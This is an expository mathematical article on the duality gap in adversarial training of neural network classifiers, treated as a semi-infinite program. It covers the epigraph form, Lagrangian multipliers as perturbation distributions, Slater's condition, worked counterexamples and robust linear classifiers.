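# The duality gap in adversarial training written as a semi-infinite program

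## Adversarial training as a problem with infinitely many constraints

Adversarial training fits a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the network's answer. It lowers the average error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit, whereas ordinary training lowers the average error on the unmodified examples. Because the attacker can choose from infinitely many changes, the method amounts to an optimisation problem with finitely many unknowns (the network's weights) and infinitely many constraints, which is called a semi-infinite program.

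A constrained minimisation problem has a dual problem, which replaces the constraints with weighted penalties for violating them. The dual is often easier to solve, and its optimal value never exceeds that of the original, or primal, problem. The difference between the two optimal values is the duality gap. Solving the dual gives the primal optimal value if the gap is zero and a smaller value if the gap is positive.

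### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make an image classifier misclassify a picture. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast method for generating such inputs, known as adversarial examples. Adding these examples to training lowered a network's test error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

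*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that this weakness exists before training. It proves that in a convolutional network with random weights, a single gradient step flips the network's decision with probability at least 0.95. For an input x with d coordinates, most of them not close to zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest that works. This length is roughly the size of one typical coordinate, but the change is spread over all d of them. The proof covers networks of constant depth with smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much.

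Some notation makes the training problem precise. Let $f_\theta$ be the network with weights θ, let (x, y) be an input with its correct label, and let ℓ be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The perturbation set Δ contains every change δ that the attacker may add to x. In image work Δ is usually a small ball. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. The robust loss on one example is the largest loss over Δ, and adversarial training minimises its average over the data:

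$$P^\star=\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objective central to the subject and traces problems of this form back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. The inner maximisation attacks a given network, and the outer minimisation trains a network to withstand the attack. The objective is attractive because a small robust loss guarantees that no perturbation in Δ does much harm, whichever algorithm the attacker uses to look for one.

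The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient ascent, abbreviated PGD because it is projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. It starts from some δ in Δ, often a random one. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, moves every coordinate a fixed distance in the direction of its gradient's sign, and, if the result is outside Δ, replaces it with the nearest point in Δ. After a set number of steps, the training algorithm updates the weights using x + δ instead of x.

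The loss is not concave in δ, so PGD may stop at a local maximum, and the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but noted that an isolated higher peak could still exist. PGD is still in regular use. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet classifiers trained against three-step PGD and tested against a 100-step version.

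### The epigraph form

The maximum inside the objective is awkward because each evaluation of the outer problem requires solving an inner one. Rewriting the maximum as a minimisation with inequality constraints removes it. For example, the largest of the numbers 3, 5 and 2 is the smallest number t that satisfies 3 ≤ t, 5 ≤ t and 2 ≤ t. This is called the epigraph form, because the epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph.

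Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, apply the device to every example at once. Each example needs its own ceiling, so t becomes a function t(x, y):

$$P^\star=\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\Delta\text{ and all }(x,y).$$

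This problem is equivalent to the original. For a fixed θ, any t that satisfies the constraints is at least as large as the robust loss on every example, because the worst perturbation is one of the δ's the constraints cover. The average of t is therefore at least the average robust loss. Setting t equal to the robust loss on each example satisfies every constraint and attains this bound. Minimising over t therefore gives the original objective, and minimising that over θ gives the same P*.

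With a training set of N examples, t is N numbers. The problem is then "semi-infinite", meaning that it has finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. With the full data distribution, t is a function, so the unknowns are infinite too, but Robey and colleagues keep the name. They impose the constraint for almost every (x, δ, y), which ignores sets of zero volume, whereas Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, imposes it for all. The two versions agree for a continuous loss and a ball Δ, because a constraint that fails at one δ also fails throughout a small neighbourhood of it.

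The rewritten problem is linear in t, which makes duality a natural tool for it. But the loss of a deep network is as nonconvex in its weights θ as before, and the standard theorems that rule out a duality gap assume convexity.

### Prices that add up to one

The next step attaches a price, or multiplier, to every constraint. Write λ(δ | x, y) ≥ 0 for the price on the constraint that belongs to perturbation δ of example (x, y). The Lagrangian adds the priced violations to the objective:

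$$L(\theta,t,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[t(x,y)+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta\,|\,x,y)\,\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-t(x,y)\big]\,d\delta\Big].$$

A violated constraint raises L, and a constraint with room to spare lowers it. Collecting the terms that contain t gives

$$L(\theta,t,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[t(x,y)\Big(1-\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta\,|\,x,y)\,d\delta\Big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta\,|\,x,y)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\,d\delta\Big].$$

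The dual requires minimizing L over both θ and t with the multipliers fixed. The constraints are now part of the objective, so t can take any value. If the multipliers for each example in some group add up to more than one, the coefficient of t is negative there, and raising t decreases L without limit. If they add up to less than one, lowering t does the same. The minimum is therefore finite only if the multipliers for almost every example add up to one, in which case t drops out of L.

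Non-negative prices that total one are a probability distribution. So the multipliers of the epigraph form are, for each example, a distribution over perturbations, and what remains of the Lagrangian is the average loss under random perturbations from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

Suppose Δ held only three perturbations, with losses 3, 5 and 2. Weights λ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would give an average loss of 3.7, while putting all the weight on the second perturbation would give the true maximum of 5. Some familiar training methods fit the same formula with λ fixed in advance. Robey and colleagues point out that adding random noise to the inputs is one of them.

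### Weak duality and the gap

For a given λ, let d(λ) be the smallest average loss that any choice of weights can reach against it. The dual value is the best of these numbers:

$$D^\star=\max_{\lambda}\ d(\lambda)=\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

(Where a maximum or minimum is not attained, read the least upper or greatest lower bound.) Weak duality is the statement that D* ≤ P*, and its proof takes two lines. For every λ and every θ,

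$$d(\lambda)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The left end does not depend on θ and the right end does not depend on λ, so maximising the left end over λ and minimising the right end over θ gives D* ≤ P*.

The first inequality holds because a minimum is no larger than any single value, and the second because an average is no larger than a maximum. The proof does not use convexity, so weak duality holds for every network architecture. The duality gap is P* − D*, and strong duality means this gap is zero.

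Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, interpret the primal and dual values as the values of two versions of a game. In the primal version, the defender picks a network and the attacker responds to it. In the dual version, the attacker must commit to a way of perturbing the data before seeing the network. The attacker never does worse by moving second, which is weak duality, and the duality gap is how much the attacker gains by doing so.

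### Three questions under one name

"Strong duality" can refer to three different equalities in this setting, and a proof of one says little about the others.

**Fixed weights.** Hold θ still and compare two attackers, one who picks the single worst δ for each example and one who picks a distribution over Δ. Do they reach the same average loss? They do under mild conditions, as Meunier and colleagues and Robey and colleagues each showed, and the equality turns the objective into

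$$P^\star=\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

Robey and colleagues proved this equality, and it is what they mean when they call adversarial training equivalent to a problem over perturbation distributions. The maximum over λ is still inside the minimum over θ, so the attacker still sees the weights.

Swapping the minimum over weights and the maximum over distributions can change the value, in which case P* ≠ D*. Meunier and colleagues give an example on the real line that is small enough to check by hand. Half of the data is at 0 with label −1. The other half has label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. One classifier predicts +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 elsewhere, and the other predicts +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. The loss is 1 for an error and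 0 otherwise.

Suppose the class contains only these two classifiers. Against either one, the attacker can cause every point to be misclassified. It moves the points at ±1 to 0 where necessary, and the points at 0 to whichever side the classifier labels +1. Hence P* = 1. If the attacker must commit first, its best plan is to send the points at ±1 to 0, which fools both classifiers, and each point at 0 left or right with equal probability, which fools either classifier half of the time. The loss is 1/2 + 1/4, so D* = 3/4 and the gap is 1/4.

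The gap depends on the class of classifiers as much as on the data. Adding a third classifier that always outputs −1 lowers P* to 1/2, because that classifier is wrong on exactly half of the data whatever the attacker does. Under the attacker's committed plan, every classifier in the class still has an error of at least 1/2, so D* is also 1/2 and there is no longer a gap.

In game-theoretic terms, a pure Nash equilibrium is a single network and a single attack such that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. If such a pair exists, P* and D* are equal. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that the game with deterministic choices does not always have a pure Nash equilibrium.

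**The clean-accuracy constraint.** Robust models are usually less accurate on unperturbed, or clean, inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was lower by between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and on Δ. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

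Robey and colleagues therefore look for the most robust network among those whose average clean loss is at most a chosen level ρ:

$$P_c^\star=\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\rho.$$

Here there is a single extra constraint, and its multiplier is a single number μ ≥ 0 (they write it ν). The dual value is

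$$D_c^\star=\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]+\mu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\rho\Big)\Big\}.$$

Weak duality again gives $D_c^\star\le P_c^\star$. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, treat the general case with any finite number of such constraints. They stress that the dual value of a non-convex problem is a lower bound that may not be tight, and they bound the gap for network classes that are rich enough. According to Robey's thesis, the theory also covers the reversed problem, with the clean loss as the objective and the robust loss as the constraint.

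The maximum over δ stays inside the minimum over θ in $D_c^\star$, so this dual never performs the swap. A harsher dual would price both kinds of constraint and let the attacker commit to λ before the choice of weights. Its value, $D_{c,\lambda}^\star$, can only be lower:

$$D_{c,\lambda}^\star\ \le\ D_c^\star\ \le\ P_c^\star.$$

A theorem that brings $D_c^\star$ close to $P_c^\star$ therefore does not bound the gap in the left-hand inequality. Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their training problem. It concerns the multiplier on the clean-accuracy constraint and does not show that the attacker's maximization can be moved outside the minimization over models.

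### What a gap does to a dual method

In the example on the real line, a defender who trains against the attacker's committed plan ends up with one of the two original classifiers and measures an error of 3/4. An attacker who sees the finished classifier raises the error to 1. The training procedure found an optimum of D*, but the defender will face an attacker of the kind that P* describes.

The clean-accuracy constraint can fail in another way. Suppose a class contains only three networks and the limit on clean loss is ρ = 0.20.

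| Network | Robust loss | Clean loss | Dual objective at price μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.1μ |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.1μ |
| C | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Network A violates the limit, and C is the more robust of the two that satisfy it, so $P_c^\star$ = 0.65. A dual method chooses the network with the smallest entry in the last column. That is A for μ below 2 and B for μ above 2, so no value of μ selects C. At μ = 2, A and B tie at 0.60, which is the dual value. The gap is only 0.05, yet the method returns either A, which violates the limit, or B, whose robust loss is 0.15 higher than C's.

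Practitioners often add the clean loss to the objective with a hand-picked weight. This can fail in the same way, because the weight is a fixed μ. Chamon and colleagues warn that for non-convex problems there may be no set of weights that recovers the constrained solution, in which case further tuning cannot help.

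## When a convex semi-infinite program has no duality gap

In the table of three networks, the dual value was 0.60, and no network within the limit on clean loss had a robust loss that low. Suppose we could choose any weight vector and both losses were convex in the weights, meaning that the loss at any point between two weight vectors is at most the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The network with weights halfway between those of A and B would then have a clean loss of at most 0.20 and a robust loss of at most 0.60. It would meet the limit and attain the dual value, so there would be no gap.

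A convex program with finitely many constraints has no duality gap if it satisfies one mild extra condition. When there are infinitely many constraints, whether a gap exists also depends on how the constraints vary with their index.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

Shapiro (2008), in *Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions*, surveys the theory for problems of the form

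$$\min_{u\in\mathbb{R}^n}\ F(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(u,\omega)\le 0\ \text{ for all }\omega\in\Omega.$$

The index ω labels the constraints, and Ω may be infinite. A multiplier λ is a non-negative measure on Ω, which spreads a total price over the constraints and may put a positive amount on a single one. The Lagrangian is F(u) + ∫ g(u, ω) dλ(ω). Suppose that the primal value is finite and that four conditions hold:

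- F is convex, and g(u, ω) is convex in u for each fixed ω.
- Ω is compact. For a set in ordinary space this means closed and bounded.
- g is continuous in u and ω together.
- Slater's condition: some point û, with F(û) finite, satisfies g(û, ω) < 0 for every ω.

Then the duality gap is zero, and some multiplier attains the dual value. Shapiro uses the term "strong duality" only when both hold. F may be infinite outside a closed convex set, so the theorem also covers problems that restrict u to such a set.

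None of the conditions restricts the shape of g as a function of ω. In adversarial training, ω is the perturbation δ, so the loss can have any number of local maxima in δ.

Let v(z) be the optimal value after replacing each constraint with the tighter one g(u, ω) + z(ω) ≤ 0. In a convex problem, v is a convex function of z. If its graph has a supporting hyperplane at z = 0, the slopes of that hyperplane are optimal multipliers, which give the rate at which the optimal value rises as the constraints tighten. Without convexity, every hyperplane that stays below the graph may pass beneath the point (0, v(0)). The duality gap is the vertical distance from that point to the highest such hyperplane.

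Slater's condition keeps the slopes finite. If g(û, ω) ≤ −ε for all ω, then û stays feasible under any tightening smaller than ε, so v cannot jump to infinity right next to z = 0. The margin also limits the prices. Since the gap is zero, an optimal λ satisfies

$$\text{primal value}\ \le\ F(\hat u)+\int g(\hat u,\omega)\,d\lambda(\omega)\ \le\ F(\hat u)-\varepsilon\,\lambda(\Omega),$$

so the total price λ(Ω) is at most (F(û) − primal value)/ε. Under the other hypotheses the converse is also true: if the gap is zero and the optimal multipliers form a nonempty bounded set, then Slater's condition holds.

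Compactness and continuity supply the number ε, because a continuous function that is negative on all of a compact set has a largest value there, and that value is negative. They also guarantee that the slopes form a measure on Ω, and this can fail even when the margin is generous. Basu, Martin and Ryan (2013), in *On the sufficiency of finite support duals in semi-infinite linear programming*, give an example with one constraint for each natural number i:

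$$\inf\ u_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_1+\frac{u_2}{i^2}\ \ge\ \frac{2}{i},\qquad i=1,2,3,\dots$$

The point (3, 0) satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least 1. The point (1/r, r) is feasible for every r > 0, so the objective can get arbitrarily close to 0, and letting i grow shows that u₁ cannot be negative. The primal value is therefore 0. In the dual, the nonnegative multipliers must sum to 1 to match the coefficient of u₁, and the sum of multiplier/i² must be 0 to match that of u₂. The second condition forces every multiplier to be zero, which contradicts the first, so the dual has no feasible point and the gap is infinite.

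The dual has no multiplier for the limiting constraint u₁ ≥ 0, the one "at i = ∞". Basu and colleagues close the gap by allowing a multiplier that depends on the limit of a sequence. Adding the limiting constraint to the list, which makes the index set compact, also closes the gap. The usual Δ is a closed ball of perturbations, which already contains all its limit points, so this failure does not arise.

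### A convex program with a gap

López and Still (2005), in *Semi-infinite programming*, give a linear program with a compact index set and continuous coefficients that nevertheless has a gap of 1. With s as the index, it reads

$$\min\ u_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s^2u_1+s\,u_2\ge 0\ \text{ for all }s\in[0,1],\qquad u_2\ge -1.$$

For positive s, dividing the constraint by s gives s·u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0. Letting s shrink to zero gives u₂ ≥ 0. The point (0, 0) is feasible, so the primal value is 0.

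For the dual, put a measure λ on the constraints indexed by s and a price η ≥ 0 on u₂ ≥ −1. The Lagrangian is

$$u_2-\int\big(s^2u_1+s\,u_2\big)\,d\lambda(s)-\eta\,(u_2+1).$$

Its minimum over u is finite only if the coefficients of u₁ and u₂ both vanish, which means ∫ s² dλ = 0 and ∫ s dλ + η = 1. By the first equation, all the mass of λ is at s = 0, so ∫ s dλ = 0. The second equation then gives η = 1, and the dual value is −1.

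Slater's condition fails here because the constraint at s = 0 is 0 ≥ 0, which no point satisfies strictly. This matters because the whole family of constraints implies u₂ ≥ 0, but no finite subset does. If s₀ is the smallest positive index in a finite subset, the point (1/s₀, −1) satisfies every constraint in it. Goberna and López (2018), in *Recent contributions to linear semi-infinite optimization*, call a system Farkas–Minkowski when every linear inequality it implies follows from finitely many of its constraints. For linear programs with a compact index set and continuous coefficients, Slater's condition guarantees this property, which in turn gives a zero duality gap and an attained dual value.

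The gap depends on how the constraints are written. Writing the family instead as s·u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0 for all s in [0, 1] leaves the feasible set unchanged, but the point (1, 1) now satisfies every constraint strictly, and a multiplier of 1 at s = 0 gives a dual value of 0. Basu, Martin and Ryan (2015), in *Strong duality and sensitivity analysis in semi-infinite linear programming*, credit earlier work by Charnes and co-authors and by Duffin and Karlovitz with showing how to reformulate a linear program with a gap so that the gap closes. That earlier work also corrected errors in the original duality proof by Alfréd Haar, who founded the theory.

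Basu and colleagues keep the constraints and allow more general multipliers. In López and Still's program, such a multiplier can take a constraint's coefficients as functions of s and return their slopes at s = 0. It turns s² into 0 and s into 1, as the dual requires, and gives the dual a value of 0. But it is not a measure on [0, 1], and a multiplier like this would be no use to an attacker in adversarial training, who needs a distribution to draw perturbations from.

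*Projection* (Basu, Martin and Ryan, 2013) gives a mechanical way to find the gap. The method introduces a variable z for the objective, with z − u₂ ≥ 0, and eliminates variables by adding pairs of constraints in which they have opposite signs. Eliminating u₂ leaves z ≥ −1 and, for 0 < s ≤ 1, z + s·u₁ ≥ 0. The variable u₁ cannot be eliminated this way because its nonzero coefficients are all positive. The paper calls such a variable "dirty" and proves that every duality gap requires one. The inequality without u₁ gives the dual value, −1. The others force z ≥ 0 for any u₁, because s can be arbitrarily small, and 0 is the primal value.

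Slater's condition is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. *On Solving a Class of Fractional Semi-infinite Polynomial Programming Problems* (2020) considers the constraints ωu ≤ 0 for all ω in [−1, 1]. Only u = 0 satisfies them, and Slater's condition fails because the constraint at ω = 0 is 0 ≤ 0, which never holds strictly. The system still meets a weaker closedness condition that guarantees a zero gap in convex problems, and here the two constraints at ω = ±1 imply all the others. Shapiro gives another sufficient condition that is often easy to check: a convex program has no gap if its set of optimal solutions is nonempty and bounded. López and Still's program does not meet this condition, because its optimal solutions are all points with u₂ = 0 and u₁ ≥ 0, an unbounded set.

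### Why finitely many perturbations are enough

An optimal multiplier could in principle spread its mass over all of Ω, but it never has to. Carathéodory's theorem, in its version for cones, states that if a vector in n-dimensional space is a non-negative combination of vectors from some set, then at most n of those vectors suffice to produce it. Take differentiable F and g, with no further restriction on u. At an optimal u*, the gradient of the Lagrangian vanishes:

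$$-\nabla F(u^\star)=\int\nabla_u g(u^\star,\omega)\,d\lambda(\omega).$$

The right-hand side is a non-negative combination of constraint gradients in n dimensions. Only constraints that hold with equality at u* can have positive multipliers, since a positive multiplier on a slack constraint would make the Lagrangian smaller than the primal value. We can therefore replace λ with a measure made up of at most n atoms, which are single points of positive mass. Shapiro proves this without assuming differentiability, for any problem that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses and has an optimal solution. Keeping only the constraints at the atoms leaves the optimal value unchanged.

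For adversarial training with p weights and N examples, the unknowns in the epigraph form are the weights and the N upper bounds t on the losses, so n = p + N. Each example needs at least one atom because its multipliers must sum to a fixed positive total, which leaves at most p further atoms. So when the theorem applies, at most p examples need a mixture of perturbations, and a single perturbation is enough for each of the others. This bound is of little use for a network with more weights than training examples, but it is informative for a small model fitted to a large dataset.

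Atoms also affect the formula for the Lagrangian in the previous section, which treated λ(δ | x, y) as a density. A density can concentrate more and more tightly around a point but cannot put positive mass on it, so with densities the dual value may be a least upper bound that no λ attains.

### Slater's condition is free in the epigraph form

The constraints only require each ceiling tᵢ to be at least the loss on example i under every δ. For any weights θ, setting each tᵢ one unit above the robust loss on example i satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least 1. The robust loss is finite because the loss is continuous in δ and Δ is compact. This construction does not depend on the architecture, so Slater's condition holds for deep networks as well as linear models.

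The objective is linear because it is the average of the tᵢ, and the primal value is finite if the loss is non-negative. Each constraint is linear in tᵢ, so for a fixed δ it is convex in (θ, t) exactly when the loss is convex in θ. If Δ is compact and the loss is continuous, the only remaining condition to check is that the loss is convex in the weights.

Raising t does not loosen the constraint on clean accuracy, so Slater's condition also requires a network whose clean loss is strictly below ρ.

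The discussion so far assumes a finite training set. The version for the full data distribution has infinitely many unknowns. Goberna and Volle (2022), in *Duality for convex infinite optimization on linear spaces*, treat such problems, when convex, by replacing all the constraints with a single bound on their supremum. Under a strong form of Slater's condition, the resulting problem has no duality gap. However, its dual has only one multiplier, which multiplies the supremum over all constraints, so in adversarial training the maximum over δ would stay inside the minimum over θ. The result therefore does not cover an attacker who chooses λ before θ is chosen.

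### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a single training example has loss (θ − δ)², where the weight θ and the perturbation δ both lie in [−1, 1]. The attacker maximizes the loss by setting δ to the endpoint farther from θ, so the robust loss is (1 + |θ|)². This is smallest at θ = 0, so P* = 1.

Now let the attacker commit to a distribution λ with mean m. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[(\theta-\delta)^2\big]=(\theta-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\delta).$$

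The defender's best reply is θ = m, which makes the objective equal to the variance. The dual value is therefore the largest variance that a distribution on [−1, 1] can have.

| Attacker's committed plan | Defender's best θ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always δ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| δ uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 1/3 |
| δ = −1 or δ = 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Since δ² never exceeds 1, neither does the variance, so D* = P* = 1. Any single δ gives a value of only 0, because the defender sets θ = δ. The optimal plan has two atoms, the most that Carathéodory's theorem requires with one weight and one ceiling.

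The loss is convex in δ, so the attacker's maximisation problem is non-concave, and when θ = 0 it has a local maximum at each end of the interval. The theorem still applies because it only requires convexity in θ. Reversing the sign of the loss removes this convexity and creates a duality gap.

Problems of this kind are older than the theory of semi-infinite duality. Goberna and López describe a method that Remez published in 1934 for fitting a polynomial to a function by minimizing the largest error on an interval. The example above fits a constant, θ, to the function δ on [−1, 1].

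### Robust linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes w·x + b and predicts the sign. With labels y = ±1, its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which is zero only when the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Let the attacker change each coordinate of x by at most ε, so that Δ is an ℓ∞ ball. The loss grows as y(w·δ) falls, and the attacker can lower this product one coordinate at a time by choosing δⱼ = −εy·sign(wⱼ). The robust loss is therefore

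$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big(0,\,1-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\max\big(0,\ 1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The extra term sits inside the hinge, so an example that the classifier gets right by a wide enough margin contributes no penalty at all. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty, added outside the loss, would apply regardless.

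Adversarial training of a linear classifier with the hinge loss on a finite dataset has no duality gap, because it meets every hypothesis. For a fixed δ, the hinge loss is the larger of zero and a function linear in (w, b), so it is convex. The ball is compact and the loss is continuous. Slater's condition holds because the ceilings t can be made large enough to satisfy every constraint strictly. The same argument applies to any loss that is convex and continuous in the classifier's output, such as the logistic loss.

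A small example illustrates the optimal committed attack. Every input is y·(1, 0.1), so the first feature indicates the label strongly and the second weakly. We set ε = 0.3, use no bias b, and restrict the weights to between −1 and 1. The best robust classifier is w = (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight, and P* = 0.3.

Suppose the attacker pushes both features as far as possible against the label. The inputs become y·(0.7, −0.2), and the defender replies with w = (1, −1) for a loss of only 0.1. The weak feature is still informative because the attack reversed its sign. If the attacker instead shifts the features by 0.3 and 0.1, the inputs become y·(0.7, 0). The weak feature is now useless, the defender's lowest possible loss is 0.3, and D* equals P*. Training against the first attack would work badly, since the robust loss of w = (1, −1) is 0.7.

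Even against the optimal attack, the defender has best replies other than the robust classifier. The second weight has no effect on inputs of the form y·(0.7, 0), so w = (1, 1) also achieves a loss of 0.3, although its robust loss is 0.5. A zero gap ensures that the robust solution is one of the best replies to an optimal λ, but not that it is the only one. Adding a small multiple of the squared length of w to the training objective makes the best reply unique, and that reply is then the robust solution of the modified problem.

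Robust linear models were a standard application of semi-infinite programming well before adversarial training. López and Still describe an investor who divides money among several shares and wants the best guaranteed value after a year, knowing only that the returns lie in a compact set. The investor maximises a number v subject to the constraint that the portfolio is worth at least v for all returns in that set. This problem has the same epigraph form as adversarial training, with returns in place of perturbations.

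The theorem also applies to some models that are far from linear in the input. One example is a network in which all layers but the last are frozen, and only the last is retrained against attacks on the input. The output is linear in the trainable weights, so with a convex loss, continuous frozen layers and a compact Δ there is no gap, however irregular the loss is as a function of δ. The problem may still be hard to solve. López and Still point out that just checking whether a candidate satisfies all the constraints requires solving a global optimisation problem over the index, and this problem is generally non-convex even in linear semi-infinite programs.

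The training problem is no longer convex once a second layer is trained. A network with output θ₁θ₂x fits the data point x = 1, y = 1 perfectly with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but its squared error is 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). Some two-layer networks have convex reformulations, but the training problem for a deep network in its original weights does not meet the theorem's convexity condition.

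## The attacker's problem when the network is fixed

With a deep network, the convexity condition fails because the loss is not convex in the weights. When the weights are fixed, the only unknowns in the epigraph form are the ceilings t, and the program is linear in them, however irregular the network is. Robey and colleagues use this to have the attacker choose a probability distribution over perturbations instead of searching for a single worst one. This doesn't change the value of the attacker's problem, so a duality gap in adversarial training must have another source.

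### The equality and its proof

Proposition 3.1 of their paper is the fixed-weights equality from the first section:

$$P^\star=\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

It assumes that the loss belongs to the space $L^p$ for some p strictly between 1 and infinity, so its p-th power has a finite average. The multipliers λ are probability densities in $L^q$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the integral of λ times the loss is finite. A bounded loss satisfies the assumption for every p.

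The proof starts from the epigraph form, written as a minimum over θ and t of the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of the Lagrangian. The inner maximum enforces the constraints, because if one is violated, increasing its multiplier sends the Lagrangian to infinity. The proof then puts the minimisation over θ outermost. For each θ, the remaining problem is a linear program in t, so strong duality allows the minimum over t and the maximum over λ to be swapped. As in the first section, minimising over t forces the multipliers for each example to sum to one and leaves the average loss under λ.

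Only the exchange of t and λ needs a duality theorem, and Robey and colleagues justify it by the linearity in t. Linearity alone is not enough with infinitely many constraints, since López and Still's program is linear and has a duality gap of 1. For a finite dataset, a continuous loss and a compact Δ, the theorem in Shapiro's survey justifies the exchange, because large enough ceilings satisfy Slater's condition. But that theorem allows multipliers that are point masses, which densities cannot represent.

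Let g(δ) be the loss on one example under perturbation δ, and let S be the least upper bound of g on Δ. If Δ is a ball or a similar solid set, the least upper bound of the average loss over densities λ is also S. No average of g can exceed S. For any v below S, g exceeds v on a region of positive volume because g is continuous. Spreading λ evenly over that region gives an average loss above v, and v can be as close to S as we like.

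With a full data distribution, these regions may be so small for some examples that the densities on them grow without limit and λ falls outside $L^q$. We can avoid this by using the uniform density on Δ for every example whose region has volume below some cutoff. As the cutoff shrinks, such examples become rare, and if the loss is bounded, their effect on the average vanishes.

The best λ generally depends on θ, so the equality for each fixed θ does not guarantee a zero duality gap in the full problem. In the first section's example on the real line, the equality holds for each of the two classifiers, but the gap is 1/4 because no single distribution causes both classifiers to err on every point.

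The equality narrows down the cause of such a gap. The densities form a convex set and the average loss is linear in λ, so the attacker's side meets the convexity requirements of the standard minimax theorems, even if the loss has thousands of local maxima in δ. Whether the minimum over θ and the maximum over λ can be swapped without changing the value therefore depends on the networks.

### Why "maximum" should read "supremum"

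A density λ falls short of the worst case by

$$S-\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,g(\delta)\,d\delta=\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,\big(S-g(\delta)\big)\,d\delta .$$

The right-hand side is zero only if λ puts all of its mass on the worst perturbations, where g equals S. A density can do this only if those perturbations fill a positive volume. Otherwise densities can approach S but never attain it.

A density attains the maximum in some problems but not in others. For a linear classifier with no zero weights and a positive robust hinge loss, the worst perturbation is a single corner of the box Δ, so no density attains the maximum. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the perturbations that cause an error usually fill a region of positive volume, and the uniform density on that region attains the maximum.

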